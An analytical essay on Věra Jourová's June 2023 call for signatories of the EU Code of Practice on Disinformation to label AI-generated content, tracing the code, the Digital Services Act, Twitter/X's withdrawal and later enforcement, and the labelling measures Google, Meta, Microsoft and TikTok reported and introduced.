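# Věra Jourová's June 2023 call for disinformation code signatories to label AI content

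## The disinformation code and what Jourová asked of its signatories

On 5 June 2023 Věra Jourová, the European Commission's Vice-President for values and transparency, asked the companies and organisations that had signed the EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation (the disinformation code) to start detecting and labelling content made with artificial intelligence. The code is a voluntary agreement on how to deal with false and misleading material online. Its signatories included Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok. Twitter had left ten days earlier. Chan (2023), in *Europe calls for tech companies to fight disinformation by labeling AI-generated content*, reported for the Associated Press that Jourová wanted the labels immediately, although the EU's law on the subject, the AI Act, was still years from taking effect.

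Nothing obliged the companies to comply. How much she was asking for depends on what they had already promised.

### How the code works

Large platforms and advertising bodies agreed on the first version of the code in 2018. The European Commission describes it as the world's first self-regulatory instrument against disinformation. The Commission defines disinformation as false or misleading content that people spread to deceive, or for economic or political gain, and that may cause public harm. The code is self-regulatory in that the signatories draft and carry out the commitments, while the Commission issues guidance and assesses the results.

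According to *Questions and Answers*, the Commission's explanatory note on the revision, a 2020 assessment found that platforms applied the first version of the code unevenly from country to country, that its commitments left out important areas, and that nobody had an adequate way to monitor it. The Commission published guidance on fixing these problems in May 2021, and the signatories rewrote the code with help from a consultancy and a constitutional lawyer, Oreste Pollicino, who acted as go-between. The new version came out on 16 June 2022 with 34 signatories, including Twitter, according to the European Commission's launch press release, *Disinformation* (2022). There were 44 by the time of Jourová's request, Birchard (2023) reported in *AI content* for the broadcaster Deutsche Welle. Many were fact-checkers, advertising associations and campaign groups, so in practice a request to label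 AI content concerned only a handful of signatories.

The 2022 text has 44 commitments and 128 more specific measures, according to the European Commission's *The Strengthened Code of Practice on Disinformation 2022* (2022). They cover advertising revenue, political advertising, fake accounts and other manipulation, tools for users, data for researchers, and fact-checking. No signatory has to accept them all. Under the *Code of Conduct on Disinformation*, the version in force since July 2025 and nearly identical to the 2022 text, each signatory files a document listing the commitments it accepts, the services they apply to, and its reasons for leaving others out. It can later drop a commitment if it explains why, or leave the code by notifying a task force that the Commission chairs.

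Signatories had six months to put the 2022 version into practice and then filed their first "baseline" reports, which reached the Commission in February 2023. After that, the largest platforms and search engines report every six months and other signatories once a year. The reports include policy descriptions and figures, such as the number of advertisements a company has rejected in each member state.

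### What the Digital Services Act adds

The Digital Services Act (DSA), an EU law of 2022, gives the code much of its weight. *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) explains that platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must identify, assess and reduce the "systemic risks" of their services, which include harm to elections and public debate. Companies that fail to do so can be fined up to 6% of their worldwide turnover. These duties began for the first group of very large platforms in late August 2023, less than three months after Jourová's press briefing.

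The law leaves the choice of remedy largely to the company. *Article 35* of the DSA lists measures that a company's response "may include". One is to prominently mark deepfakes, which are generated or manipulated images, audio or video that resemble real people, places or events and falsely appear authentic. The list does not include marking text. Rijsbosch and colleagues point out that the DSA does not directly oblige companies to label even deepfakes, so ETCentric's *EU Urges Tech Companies to Label All AI-Generated Content* overstated the law when it described the DSA as stipulating such labels.

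Following the code is one way for a very large platform to show that it is reducing the risk from disinformation. In June 2023 that link was still informal, because the code did not become an official DSA code of conduct until 1 July 2025. Thierry Breton, the commissioner for the internal market, had nevertheless warned at the 2022 launch that very large platforms which "repeatedly break the Code and do not carry out risk mitigation measures properly" could face the 6% fine. Of the two, only risk mitigation was a legal duty, so a platform that broke a promise under the code but reduced its risks adequately by other means would not have broken the law.

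### Commitment 15

Commitment 15 is the part of the code that deals with AI systems. Google reproduced its original wording in its report for the first half of 2023. Signatories that develop or operate AI systems and spread AI-generated or manipulated content through their services "commit to take into consideration the transparency obligations" in the proposed AI Act and the proposal's list of prohibited manipulative practices. Google accepted the commitment for both its search engine and YouTube.

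A promise to take a draft law into consideration commits a company to very little. The company can keep it by thinking about the draft, whatever it then decides to do. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) explains that the Commission's original text required whoever used an AI system to make a deepfake to disclose that the result was artificial. The duty did not apply to the system's provider, to personal, non-professional activity, or to platforms that merely carried other people's deepfakes. Following the draft fully, even years early, would therefore not have given Jourová the labels she asked for, because a signatory could have done so without labelling any video uploaded by the public.

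The measures under Commitment 15 are somewhat more concrete. Measure 15.1 has signatories "establish or confirm" policies against prohibited manipulative practices in AI systems that generate content, with user warnings and proactive detection as examples. Under Measure 15.2, the algorithms that platforms use for moderation should be trustworthy and respect users' rights. For both measures, signatories describe their policies but need not supply figures, so a signatory could complete this part of its report in full without disclosing how much AI content it had found or labelled, if any.

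In Commitment 14, the code also lists malicious deepfakes among the kinds of manipulation that signatories should have policies against. In Commitment 20, signatories promise users tools for checking where content came from. It cites C2PA, a technical standard for attaching a record of origin to a file. Such tools help users who already have doubts and decide to check, but they don't show a notice to anyone else.

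According to The European Conservative (2023), Jourová told the press, "The Code today does not cover these sorts of tools." This was a little unfair, because the code had dealt with AI systems and deepfakes since 2022. But her remark was fair about chatbots, since the signatories had finished their work five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and about labels, which the code did not require.

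### The requests of 5 June

Jourová met the signatories earlier the same day. According to *Signatories and Commission Assess Strengthened Code of Practice on Disinformation* (Pingen, 2023), the agenda covered fact-checking, researchers' access to data, tools for users, and recent advances in generative AI, systems that produce text, images or sound on demand. Jourová made four requests about AI.

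- Signatories should open a separate track within the code to discuss generative AI.
- Those that build generative AI into their services should add safeguards so that "malicious actors" cannot use it to produce disinformation. Her examples, as Fudzilla (2023) reported them, were Microsoft's Bing Chat and Google's Bard.
- Those whose services could spread AI-generated disinformation should introduce technology to "recognise such content and clearly label this to users".
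- Companies such as Google, Microsoft and Meta should report in July on the safeguards they had put in place.

None of these requests was legally binding, and Birchard noted that companies faced no sanction for ignoring them. The July report came closest to an existing obligation, because the largest platforms had already promised to report twice a year. Agence Europe's *Věra Jourová and Thierry Breton prepare to meet signatories* (2023), published three days before the briefing, mentions that the Commission was already expecting the July reports. Jourová added a subject for them to cover. The reports arrived on 26 September.

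The third request is considerably harder to meet than the second. Microsoft can change what Bing Chat will write because it runs the service, but a platform that labels uploads has to recognise the output of many companies' models, posted by users who may not want it identified as AI-generated.

The labelling request was also ambiguous, which the press mostly overlooked. In Jourová's spoken version, "such content" refers to AI-generated disinformation, so a platform would have to decide whether a post was false as well as whether a machine had made it. In a tweet that day, reproduced in The Decoder's *EU commissioner calls for AI content labeling, but it'll be tough*, the Commission asked signatories to "recognise AI content and clearly label it to users", with no mention of falsehood. Jourová probably meant all AI content, since that reading matches her other remarks and most newspapers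 reported it that way.

On that reading, Jourová's request went far beyond Commitment 15. Signatories had agreed to consider draft rules that would require anyone who made a deepfake to disclose it once the law applied. She wanted the platforms to label AI content themselves, including text as well as images and audio, and to start immediately.

### The case for labels at once

Jourová granted that the new tools could be "a force for good" but worried that they made convincing fakes easy to produce. Image generators, she said, "can create authentic-looking pictures of events that never occurred", and other software could imitate a person's voice from a sample a few seconds long. Chatbots could write seemingly well-researched text in seconds. Chan mentions two recent fakes: a picture of Pope Francis in a white puffy jacket, and an image of black smoke beside a building, accompanied by a claim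 of an explosion near the Pentagon. The second better illustrates her concern, since a false report of an attack can do harm before anyone checks it.

Jourová linked this to a problem the code was already failing to solve. Central and Eastern European countries were "under permanent attack" from Russian disinformation, she said, and platforms did not have enough fact-checking capacity in the smaller languages. Generative AI would probably widen that gap, because a chatbot can produce passable Slovak or Latvian at little extra cost, while a fact-checking team has to hire people who speak the language. Automatic labels would not replace those people, but if detection worked, the labels could reach places with few fact-checkers.

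In a statement before the meeting, Jourová tied the effort to the European elections of 2024, a year away. The AI Act could not arrive in time. Birchard expected it to take at least two more years, and TNW's *Label AI-generated content ‘immediately,’ EU urges big tech* (2023) described binding rules as unlikely before 2026, which proved right for the duties on marking and disclosure. A voluntary request was one of the few instruments the Commission could use before the vote, so Jourová insisted that labelling should happen "now" and "immediately".

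This is a good argument for acting before the law applied, but a weaker one for labels in particular, because it assumes that platforms could tell which content to label. Jourová's public evidence on that point was a conversation with Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive. She had asked him whether Google had developed technology fast enough to detect AI output and label it, so that people would know they were not reading the work of a real person. She said he replied, "Yes, but we are developing, we are improving the technologies further."

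The answer from Google's head is weak support for a request to a whole industry. It is second-hand, Google had an interest in seeming ready, and the second half of the answer qualifies the first. It includes no error rate and leaves open whether Google could recognise text from other companies' models. Andrea Renda, a researcher at the Centre for European Policy Studies, told Birchard that nothing guaranteed detection in real time and that he expected results "far from 100%".

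### Whether machines have a right to free speech

Jourová anticipated the objection that labelling interferes with free expression. In the fuller quotation in DeusM's *European Commission Wants Labels on AI-Generated Content*, she said protecting freedom of speech was the Commission's main task, but "I don't see any right for the machines to have the freedom of speech". On Twitter she shortened this to "Freedom of speech belongs to humans, not machines".

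It is hard to dispute that machines have no right to free expression, but a person usually writes the prompt, chooses among the results and publishes one of them, and that person does have the right. Chan's report includes an awkward case. A week earlier, the Danish prime minister, Mette Frederiksen, had used ChatGPT to write the opening of a speech to parliament, as a warning about the technology. ChatGPT produced the words, but the speech was hers, and it was political speech, which European human rights law protects most strongly.

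Her claim works better for output that no person has adopted as their own, such as posts from an automated account that nobody reviews, or an answer from Bing Chat. In those cases it supports the request for safeguards reasonably well, although a person who asks a chatbot a question still has an interest in getting an answer.

EU rules also treat freedom of expression as a right that people hold. Under the code's preamble, signatories are to balance action against disinformation with freedom of expression, including where the content is "otherwise lawful". Article 35 of the DSA requires companies to pay particular attention to fundamental rights when they choose their measures. *What constitutes a Deep Fake?* (2024) links an exception in the final AI Act's deepfake disclosure rule with freedom of expression and artistic creation.

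A stronger defence of the request does not depend on the point about machines. A labelled post stays up, its author can go on arguing for it, and readers learn one more fact about how it was made. This defence seems decisive for a realistic fake photograph. The Pentagon picture could mislead people only if they took it for a real photograph, and nobody has much of a right to have that mistake left uncorrected.

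The defence is weaker for other material, because labels affect how people treat what they read. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite studies in which AI labels reduced belief in true claims, and others in which engagement with labelled posts declined. Someone who uses AI to illustrate or translate an accurate statement may lose part of their audience for no good reason, and someone whose own work the software mistakenly labels as AI is even worse off. The problem is largest with text, since people use chatbots to correct their grammar as well as to invent news.

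The free speech objection is thus stronger the more widely a platform applies the labels. It has little force if platforms label only the DSA's category of realistic images, audio and video that would deceive, but a good deal more if they label everything a chatbot has helped to write, which is roughly what the Commission's tweet called for.

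## Twitter's withdrawal and the case against the code

Jourová's requests did not apply to Twitter, which had left the code on 26 May 2023. Twitter had signed the first version in 2018 and the stronger one in June 2022, four months before Elon Musk bought the company. He took over during the six months that signatories had to implement their commitments under the 2022 version.

### A thin report and a silent exit

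In February 2023, Twitter was the only major platform to submit an incomplete baseline report. The Commission found that the report lacked data and any commitment to empower fact-checkers, according to The Irish Times' *Twitter withdraws from EU disinformation code, commissioner says*. On transparency, DW's *EU* (2023) reports that the Commission complained Twitter had given no "specific information" and no targeted data.

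Rumours that Twitter would leave the code began on 25 May. Late the next day Thierry Breton tweeted that it had left. Twitter itself announced nothing, and a day later it had still not confirmed that it was leaving. Hendrix (2023) reports in *Musk's Twitter Ditches EU Code of Practice on Disinformation* that Twitter answered an emailed request for confirmation with a poop emoji, by then its usual reply to journalists.

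Any account of Twitter's motives is inference. DW linked the exit to Musk's wish for a "digital town square" that put free speech first. He had already rolled back rules against misinformation, and the platform now relied more on corrections written by its users. Another possible explanation is that Twitter no longer had the staff. Musk had cut thousands of jobs, including many in content moderation, and the entire Brussels office had gone. The February report doesn't settle the question, because a lack of staff and a principled objection to the code would have produced much the same document. Both explanations may be true, since the layoffs also reflected how much Musk valued moderation.

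### What leaving changed

Twitter no longer had to file reports under the code, and nobody was asking it to label AI content. This gap was awkward because the fake picture of smoke near the Pentagon had spread on Twitter only four days before the exit, helped by a paid "verified" account posing as a Bloomberg news feed.

The Commission had designated Twitter a very large platform in April 2023, so the DSA would bind it from 25 August whether or not it belonged to the code. In his tweet, Breton warned, "You can run but you can't hide." He wrote that fighting disinformation would become a legal obligation and that his teams would be "ready for enforcement".

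This was roughly right, but it made the code's duties sound more like the DSA's than they are. Hendrix likewise wrote that the DSA turned many of the code's obligations into law, which is true of researchers' access to data and public records of advertising. But the DSA does not specifically require cooperation with fact-checkers or make false statements illegal, so Twitter did shed some obligations by leaving.

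### The TrustLab pilot

In September 2023 the Commission presented a pilot study by TrustLab, a firm that measures harmful content online, comparing disinformation in Poland, Slovakia and Spain on Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn, TikTok, YouTube and Twitter, which Musk had renamed X in July. The researchers searched each service for keywords on subjects that attract false claims, and reviewers judged the more than 6,000 posts that came up. Twitter had the highest share of false or misleading posts among the results and YouTube the lowest. Jourová publicly cited the finding as a reason to watch X closely.

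The result is useful for comparing platforms, but it cannot show that leaving the code made Twitter worse. The pilot was the first of its kind, so there is no comparable measurement from when Twitter was still a signatory. Twitter's moderation cuts, made months before it left, could also explain a high figure by themselves.

The study covered only three EU countries, and searching for contested topics may turn up posts quite different from those in most people's feeds. The study also didn't separate AI-generated posts from the rest, so it can't be used to judge how much Twitter's absence from the labelling request mattered.

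### The censorship argument

On 5 June, Jourová said of Twitter's exit, "We think this is a mistake. Twitter has chosen confrontation," according to Mangin's *Věra Jourová believes Twitter made a mistake*. She said the previous management had understood that platforms needed to take on much more responsibility. She agreed that the code was voluntary, but said that by leaving it Twitter had "attracted a lot of attention", and that its compliance with European law would be scrutinised "vigorously and urgently".

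That remark is close to a concession to the code's opponents. Musk and the Republicans on the US House Judiciary Committee argue that a voluntary code is official pressure on lawful speech when a law is due to follow it.

Critics of the code start from the fact that most disinformation is legal. A government that wanted to forbid it would have to pass a law and defend that law in court. Under the code, companies agree to act against the speech themselves, and the Commission, which assesses their reports, will soon be able to fine them. A company unsure about a lawful post then has good reason to make it harder to find, because the company would have to pay any fine but only the author would lose an audience. The author also has little hope of challenging the Commission, since the platform formally made the decision.

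In a July 2025 report, the committee's Republicans added that the pressure reaches Americans because platforms tend to apply one set of moderation rules worldwide. In July 2024, after the Commission issued preliminary findings against X, Musk claimed that it had offered "an illegal secret deal" under which X would quietly censor posts and escape a fine, and that other platforms had accepted. He offered no evidence with the claim. Breton denied it and said X's staff had asked how they could settle the case.

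The Commission answers that it is applying a law the EU was entitled to pass. Cook and Chan (2026), in *EU vows to defend its stand against X*, report that its spokesman Thomas Regnier called legislating to protect citizens a "sovereign right" and said enforcement was objective and transparent. This answers the complaint about the DSA better than it answers the one about the code, which no parliament voted on. A better reply to the complaint about the code is that most of its commitments do not concern removing posts, and that signing up to any of them is optional.

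The critics are right that the code is not entirely voluntary, since two commissioners responded to Twitter's departure by promising close scrutiny. Some of that scrutiny has an innocent reason, because a platform that stops following an agreed method of reducing its risks has to show that it is using another. But pressure to stay in the code is different from pressure to suppress particular posts, and whether it leads to that depends on what the Commission goes on to punish.

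### What the Commission has punished X for

The Commission opened formal proceedings against X on 18 December 2023, the first under the DSA, and a second investigation in January 2026. Only some of the issues in these cases concern disinformation or AI content.

| Subject | Disinformation? | AI-generated content? | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkmarks, advertising records, researchers' data | Indirectly | No | €120 million fine, under appeal |
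| Illegal content | No | Not specifically | Undecided |
| Information manipulation | Yes | Not specifically | Undecided |
| Recommender systems, which choose the posts users see | Partly | No | Undecided; widened in January 2026 |
| Grok's risks, chiefly sexual images | No | Yes | Undecided |

The Commission fined X on 5 December 2025. EU Reporter's *Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* sets out three breaches. X sold blue "verified" checkmarks without meaningfully checking who was behind the accounts. Its public record of advertisements omitted their content, their topic and who had paid for them. It also obstructed researchers who wanted public data, partly by forbidding them to collect it automatically. Agence Europe gives the split as €45 million for the checkmarks, €40 million for the researchers' data and €35 million for the advertising records.

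None of this fine was for leaving false posts up. The DSA does not require platforms to verify users, but X was penalised for misleading users by saying it had verified accounts. Better advertising records and data would help outsiders find disinformation, and X can provide both without removing any posts. The code also covers both, so X gained nothing on these points by leaving it.

The fine is good but incomplete evidence against the censorship argument. The Commission's first penalty was for something else, but that doesn't show what platforms removed beforehand for fear of a penalty, which is the critics' main complaint. When the proceedings opened, ARTICLE 19, a group that campaigns for free expression, backed robust enforcement against X but also asked that the investigation protect free expression and due process.

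On the day it fined X, the Commission also closed a case about TikTok's advertising records without a fine, after TikTok made binding promises to fix them, as Pingen (2026) notes in *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act*. TikTok, unlike X, was a signatory of the code, but it more likely avoided a fine because it offered a settlement. The European Commission's log of DSA cases lists formal proceedings against two signatories, TikTok and Meta. By November 2026 the Commission had also fined two shopping sites, Temu and AliExpress, €200 million and €550 million respectively, both more than it fined X.

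X has since agreed to improve its advertising records and give eligible researchers free data. The Commission accepted the plan in July 2026 and gave X six months to carry it out, with an outside audit to follow. According to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026), the board of national regulators that advises the Commission considered the changes only partially adequate and the plan as a whole insufficient, mainly because of weak auditing. The Commission approved it anyway, after clarifying several points that X must take into account.

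X and Musk are asking the EU's General Court to annul the fine, in the first challenge to a DSA penalty to come before it. On 24 September 2026 the US government applied to join the case on their side. US officials have often called the DSA censorship, but the US Department of Justice's *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp* (2026) cites jurisdiction and company law. The department objects that the Commission acted beyond its territory and disregarded X's corporate structure to hold Musk personally liable and bring in his unrelated companies. The court could accept these objections and annul the fine without ruling on free speech.

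In almost three years, the Commission has reached no decision on the part of the 2023 proceedings that concerns disinformation. This part covers X's measures against information manipulation, notably Community Notes, through which users write and rate corrections to posts. The Commission aims to test whether the system is effective in the EU, according to CDE Almería's *Commission opens formal proceedings against X under the Digital Services Act*. A finding against X on this part would test the critics' argument far better than the fine does, because the Commission would have to say how much a platform must do about speech that is mostly legal.

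### Grok's images

In March 2024, after X had left the code, the Commission sent it a formal request for information on the risks of generative AI, including deepfakes. Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok received similar requests the same day. The DSA allowed the Commission to demand answers from X that it could no longer expect under the code.

The larger issue is Grok, an AI model made by Musk's company xAI and built into X since 2024. Users can ask it for text, images or background on a post. In late 2025 and early 2026, people used it to undress real people in photographs, including children. Vergnolle (2026) writes in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that Grok generated at least 23,000 child sexual abuse images that circulated on X.

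On 26 January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into whether X had assessed and reduced these risks, and whether it had submitted a special risk report before adding Grok's functions, according to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). The Commission also extended its earlier inquiry into how X selects posts to cover a planned switch to a Grok-based system. That part concerns AI that ranks what people write, so labelling AI content would not affect it. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president, said the investigation would show whether X had treated Europeans' rights "as collateral damage of its service", according to EUbusiness' *Brussels orders probe into X over Grok sexual images* (2026).

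Vergnolle found that X had filed three annual risk reports without assessing Grok in any of them. In one, X rated the spread of child abuse material a "low risk item". She argues that Grok is either part of X's service or a system related to it, so X had to assess it. This seems right, and it matters because a platform that may treat its own image generator as a separate product can leave the risks that tool creates out of its assessment.

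The case has little to do with disinformation, and labels would not have solved it. Labeling a picture as AI-generated does almost nothing for the person it shows undressed, because the picture harms them even if nobody believes it is real. Safeguards in the generator would have helped. Jourová asked for such safeguards in June 2023, but only against disinformation and only from companies still in the code.

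Vergnolle thinks the outcome will still matter for disinformation. She asks what anyone can expect when the harm is more contested if the Commission cannot secure real consequences for the most plainly illegal content. The Commission had still not reached a decision on Grok when she was writing on 3 December 2026. A separate EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect the same week.

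## What Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok reported and later did

The four companies did not immediately comment on Jourová's requests, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is it real or made by AI?* (2023). They responded most fully in the reports they filed under the code, which came out on 26 September rather than in July. The reports cover January to June 2023, so only the last 25 days of that period fell after her request.

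Most of the measures in the reports must therefore have been under way before Jourová spoke. But the companies were still writing over the summer, and they included some later news. TikTok mentioned a change it had made in August, and Google mentioned a pledge it had joined on 21 July. A company that had built something in response to Jourová's call by then could have mentioned it too.

Under Commitment 15, each company had to answer yes or no on whether it had introduced new measures during the period and whether it planned more in the next six months. It then described its policies. None of the four gave a figure there for AI content it had found or labelled, although they gave figures for many other things. Meta, for example, put fact-checking labels on more than 40 million Facebook posts, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Disinformation* (2023), a notice on the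 new reports.

### Safeguards in the companies' own generators

Microsoft had the most to report, because it had launched Bing Chat and Bing Image Creator in February and March 2023. Microsoft's *Code of Practice on Disinformation* (2023) describes several layers of protection. The terms of use forbid people to create disinformation with Bing, and Microsoft can suspend those who do. A "metaprompt", a set of standing instructions to the model, steers its answers, and programs trained to recognise harmful material filter them. If Image Creator's software flags a prompt that could produce a harmful image, it blocks the prompt and warns the user. Staff also review reports from around the web of people tricking the system.

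LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, had added AI writing tools for its members. It filtered members' prompts and the tools' output, and limited how much people could use new features while it watched for abuse.

On paper, Microsoft gave a substantial answer to the request for safeguards. It did not disclose how often people bypassed them, so the report cannot show how well they worked. Bing's basic protections also launched with the products, months before Jourová asked for safeguards.

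Google reported much less about Bard, the other product Jourová had named. Google's *Code of Practice on Disinformation* (2023) covers Search, YouTube and advertising, and Bard was not part of any of these. This is partly excusable because Google did not offer Bard in the EU until 13 July. Still, the only new measure Google listed under Commitment 15 was a January progress report on its AI principles. For Search's policy on manipulated media, it copied its answer from the previous report "as there is no new information to share now".

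Meta described no safeguards of this kind, but it had no generative AI assistant in its apps until the end of September 2023. Meta wrote in its next report, *Code of Practice on Disinformation* (2024), that internal and external experts had tested the new features for weaknesses and that it was training the models on safety guidelines.

### Labels on what users post

TikTok came closest to what Jourová wanted on labels. The rule in its *Code of Practice on Disinformation* (2023) prohibited AI content that showed realistic scenes unless the user disclosed it with a sticker or a caption such as "synthetic" or "altered". TikTok also banned all AI likenesses of children and private individuals, and those of public figures if they endorsed a product or a political cause.

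TikTok had announced this rule on 21 March 2023 and applied it from 21 April, more than six weeks before Jourová's briefing, so it was not a response to her request. The rule relied on uploaders to identify their own AI content, while she had asked the platforms for technology that would identify it. TikTok said it was "exploring" better detection and a switch for users to disclose AI content.

TikTok already had a similar switch for paid promotion, and people in the EU used it about 2.66 million times in the half-year, so a disclosure tool can evidently get heavy use. TikTok can count that use by country, but the count doesn't show how many people should have used the switch and didn't, which is the more important number for disinformation.

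Google planned to attach metadata under the IPTC standard to images made by its own AI. Other creators and publishers could add similar tags, and Search could then label the images. Google had announced this at its annual developer conference on 10 May, so it too came before the request. The plan relied on publishers' honesty, because someone passing off a fake photograph as real would leave the tag out.

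Google answered that it "currently has no future implementation measures to announce" for YouTube, where users upload video directly. Elsewhere in the report, it warned that such an answer might only mean that it could not reveal a launch in advance. Seven weeks later, YouTube announced a disclosure rule for AI video. The Commission had asked for the reports partly to learn what the platforms were planning, but Google's answer on YouTube was not useful for that purpose.

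Meta's answer was the weakest. Meta's *Code of Practice on Disinformation* (2023) has a plain "No" to new measures for both Facebook and Instagram. The company fell back on three existing policies:

- It removed content that broke its rules, however someone had made it.
- It removed AI-made videos likely to convince an average person that someone had said words they never said.
- Its outside fact-checkers could rate false content, including AI content.

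Meta's policy on AI videos was narrow. It did not cover still images, so it would not have applied to the fake picture of smoke near the Pentagon. It also would not have applied to a video of a politician doing something they had never done, unless the video made them appear to say something they had never said. Fact-checkers could deal with such cases, but only after someone had noticed them. Meta's only plan for the next six months was to join the code's new working group on generative AI.

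Microsoft put a small Bing icon, which anyone could crop out, in the corner of every picture from Image Creator. LinkedIn told readers when AI had helped produce its "collaborative articles". Neither measure covered AI content that users had made with other companies' tools. Microsoft argued that a search engine, which does not host users' posts, works very differently from a social network.

| Service | Safeguards in its own generators | Detection and labels |
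|---|---|---|
| Bing | Blocked prompts, filters, testing, terms of use | Icon on its own AI images |
| LinkedIn | Filters on prompts and results, limits on use | Notice on its own AI-assisted articles |
| Google Search | None specific to disinformation | Metadata planned for Google's AI images |
| YouTube | None described | Nothing to announce |
| Facebook and Instagram | None described | No labels; older rules on removal and fact-checking |
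| TikTok | General reviews of its AI systems | Disclosure by users; better detection under study |

By the end of June 2023, no company had reported a working system that recognised other people's AI content and labelled it for users.

### The working group and Jourová's verdict

The clearest result of Jourová's June request was a separate working group on generative AI, which she had asked for by name and the signatories set up within months. TikTok reported that the group would start in September, and Meta promised to take part. Six months later, Meta credited new groups on generative AI and elections with improving cooperation among the signatories. Each company still made its own decisions about labelling.

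On the day the reports were published, Jourová commended the platforms for "starting to put in place safeguards to inform users" about the artificial origin of content, according to Akin's *Signatories to the Code of Practice on Disinformation Fight Online Disinformation* (2023). She also urged them to "intensify" their efforts, because realistic AI fakes posed a particularly high risk around elections.

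"Starting" was a fair description of TikTok and Microsoft but a generous one of Meta and YouTube, which had reported nothing new that would tell users a post was artificial. Praising the platforms as a group also made it harder to see that their answers were very different.

The Commission's press release that day was more reserved. Jourová called the code "a useful exercise, but we all have to do more", as quoted in EU Reporter's *Major online platforms report on first six months under the new Code* (2023). Thierry Breton added that the reports would help the Commission assess whether very large platforms were complying with the DSA. The DSA had applied to them for a month by then, so a poor response carried more risk than it had in June.

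### What the companies introduced afterwards

Between August 2023 and the summer of 2024, all four companies introduced labels or hidden marks for AI content, and have since expanded them.

| Date | Measure | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Google begins marking images from its Imagen model with SynthID | Watermark |
| September 2023 | TikTok gives users a tool that adds an AI label | Creator disclosure |
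| September 2023 | Microsoft announces Content Credentials for Bing's AI images | Provenance metadata |
| March 2024 | YouTube introduces its tool for disclosing realistic AI content | Creator disclosure |
| May 2024 | Meta introduces "Made with AI" labels | Provenance metadata and creator disclosure |
| May 2024 | TikTok and LinkedIn begin reading Content Credentials on uploads | Provenance metadata |
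| July 2024 | Meta changes "Made with AI" to "AI info" | As before |
| November 2025 | TikTok announces a hidden mark for videos from its own AI tools | Watermark |
| November 2025 | Google's Gemini app lets users check images for SynthID | Watermark |

TikTok released its disclosure tool on 19 September 2023, a week before it published the report that described such a tool as a possibility. YouTube announced its disclosure rule that November and released its own tool to creators on 18 March 2024. The rule covers realistic video that makes a real person appear to do or say something they didn't, alters footage of a real event or place, or shows a scene that never happened. It exempts obvious fantasy, beauty filters and the use of AI to write a script. YouTube puts the notice in the description of most videos, but adds a more prominent one to the video itself for subjects such as elections,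 health and news.

Creators who want to deceive people have a reason to ignore these rules. YouTube can add a label itself and punish creators who repeatedly fail to disclose, but only after it discovers that a video is artificial. The rules therefore mainly help with creators who are careless or unaware of them.

Meta relied more on metadata. In February 2024 it said it had spent several months working with other companies on common signals that content was made with AI. Its software would check images uploaded to Facebook and Instagram for those signals. Few generators attached such signals to video and audio, so Meta required users to disclose realistic AI content in those forms.

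Meta's "Made with AI" labels soon annoyed photographers. Someone who used an AI feature in Photoshop to remove a speck from a real photograph could get the same label as someone who had generated the whole scene. The metadata correctly recorded the use of an AI tool, but Meta's wording implied that AI had made the entire picture. Meta changed the label to "AI info" in July 2024. That September it moved the label on images that AI had only edited into a menu, which was fairer to photographers but made altered photographs easier to miss.

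Microsoft's Content Credentials are records under the C2PA standard that can show which tool made an image and when, with a cryptographic signature that exposes later tampering. TikTok and LinkedIn can read these records and display a notice without asking the uploader. But a screenshot usually does not preserve the record, and some services strip metadata when they process an upload. TikTok gave this weakness as a reason for adding its own watermark in 2025.

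Google's SynthID watermark makes slight changes to an image's pixels that people can't see but Google's software can detect, often even after cropping or compression. Google later extended it to sound, video and text from its own models, and said in November 2025 that it had marked more than 20 billion items. That figure counts what Google's tools produced. An image without a SynthID watermark may still have been made by another company's model.

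The companies did much less to recognise AI content from the content itself, which is what Jourová had literally requested. Meta and TikTok both said they were working on it. Almost all the labels in the table depend on the cooperation of either the person who posts the content or the company whose model made it. None of the labels covers text that a user copies from a chatbot into a post, even though Jourová had wanted people to know when they were reading machine-generated text.

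### Did the request cause the labels?

Within a year of Jourová's June 2023 request, TikTok, YouTube and Meta all had labels for AI content, in time for the European elections of June 2024. But several of the projects behind those labels had begun before she spoke. TikTok already had its disclosure rule, Google had announced both metadata and watermarks in May, and Microsoft had promised provenance records for Bing's images on 23 May.

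Voluntary commitments to the US government better explain why companies marked their own AI output than Jourová's request does. Google, Meta, Microsoft and four other AI developers made these commitments at the White House on 21 July 2023. One was to develop reliable technical means of letting users know when content is AI-generated, according to the European Commission's research service, the JRC. Google cited the commitments in the summary of its September report and did not mention Jourová's request there. It launched SynthID five weeks after the pledge, although it must have started work on it much earlier.

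In December 2023, EU negotiators agreed that the AI Act would also require companies providing AI generators to mark their output in a machine-readable form. The duty would not apply for years, but companies that expected it had good reason to build the technology early.

Neither of these explains the labels on users' uploads very well. The American commitment covered content from the companies' own systems, and TikTok was not part of it. TikTok's disclosure tool is therefore the measure Jourová is most likely to have influenced, since it appeared three and a half months after her request and a week before the reports. But TikTok had required disclosure since April and would probably have built an easier way to do it anyway.

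There is direct evidence of another cause for Meta's wider labelling. In February 2024 its Oversight Board, the outside body that reviews its moderation decisions, ruled on an edited video of President Biden that Meta's policy on manipulated video did not cover. The Board criticised the policy for applying only to AI-made footage of people saying things they had not said. When Meta announced wider labels in April, it said it was responding to the Board. Meta had cited the same narrow policy to the Commission in September 2023 as part of its answer on AI, so the Board's specific ruling seems to have prompted a change that the earlier general request had not.

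YouTube, TikTok and Meta introduced the labels for users around the world, which also suggests that Europe was not the main reason for them. By contrast, when TikTok was preparing for the DSA in 2023, it let its European users turn off personalised recommendations. The comparison is suggestive at best, because a label is much less of a burden on a platform than a feed without personalisation, and may be just as useful outside Europe.

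Elections probably mattered more than any single request. The United States, India and the EU all held elections in 2024, and Meta mentioned that year's elections when it described its labelling plan. In February 2024, 20 technology companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok, signed a voluntary accord in Munich against deceptive AI content in elections. X also signed, nine months after leaving the disinformation code. Jourová had made the same argument about elections in June 2023, so she may have helped get the companies to consider labels, but many others were also asking for labels by the time most of them appeared.

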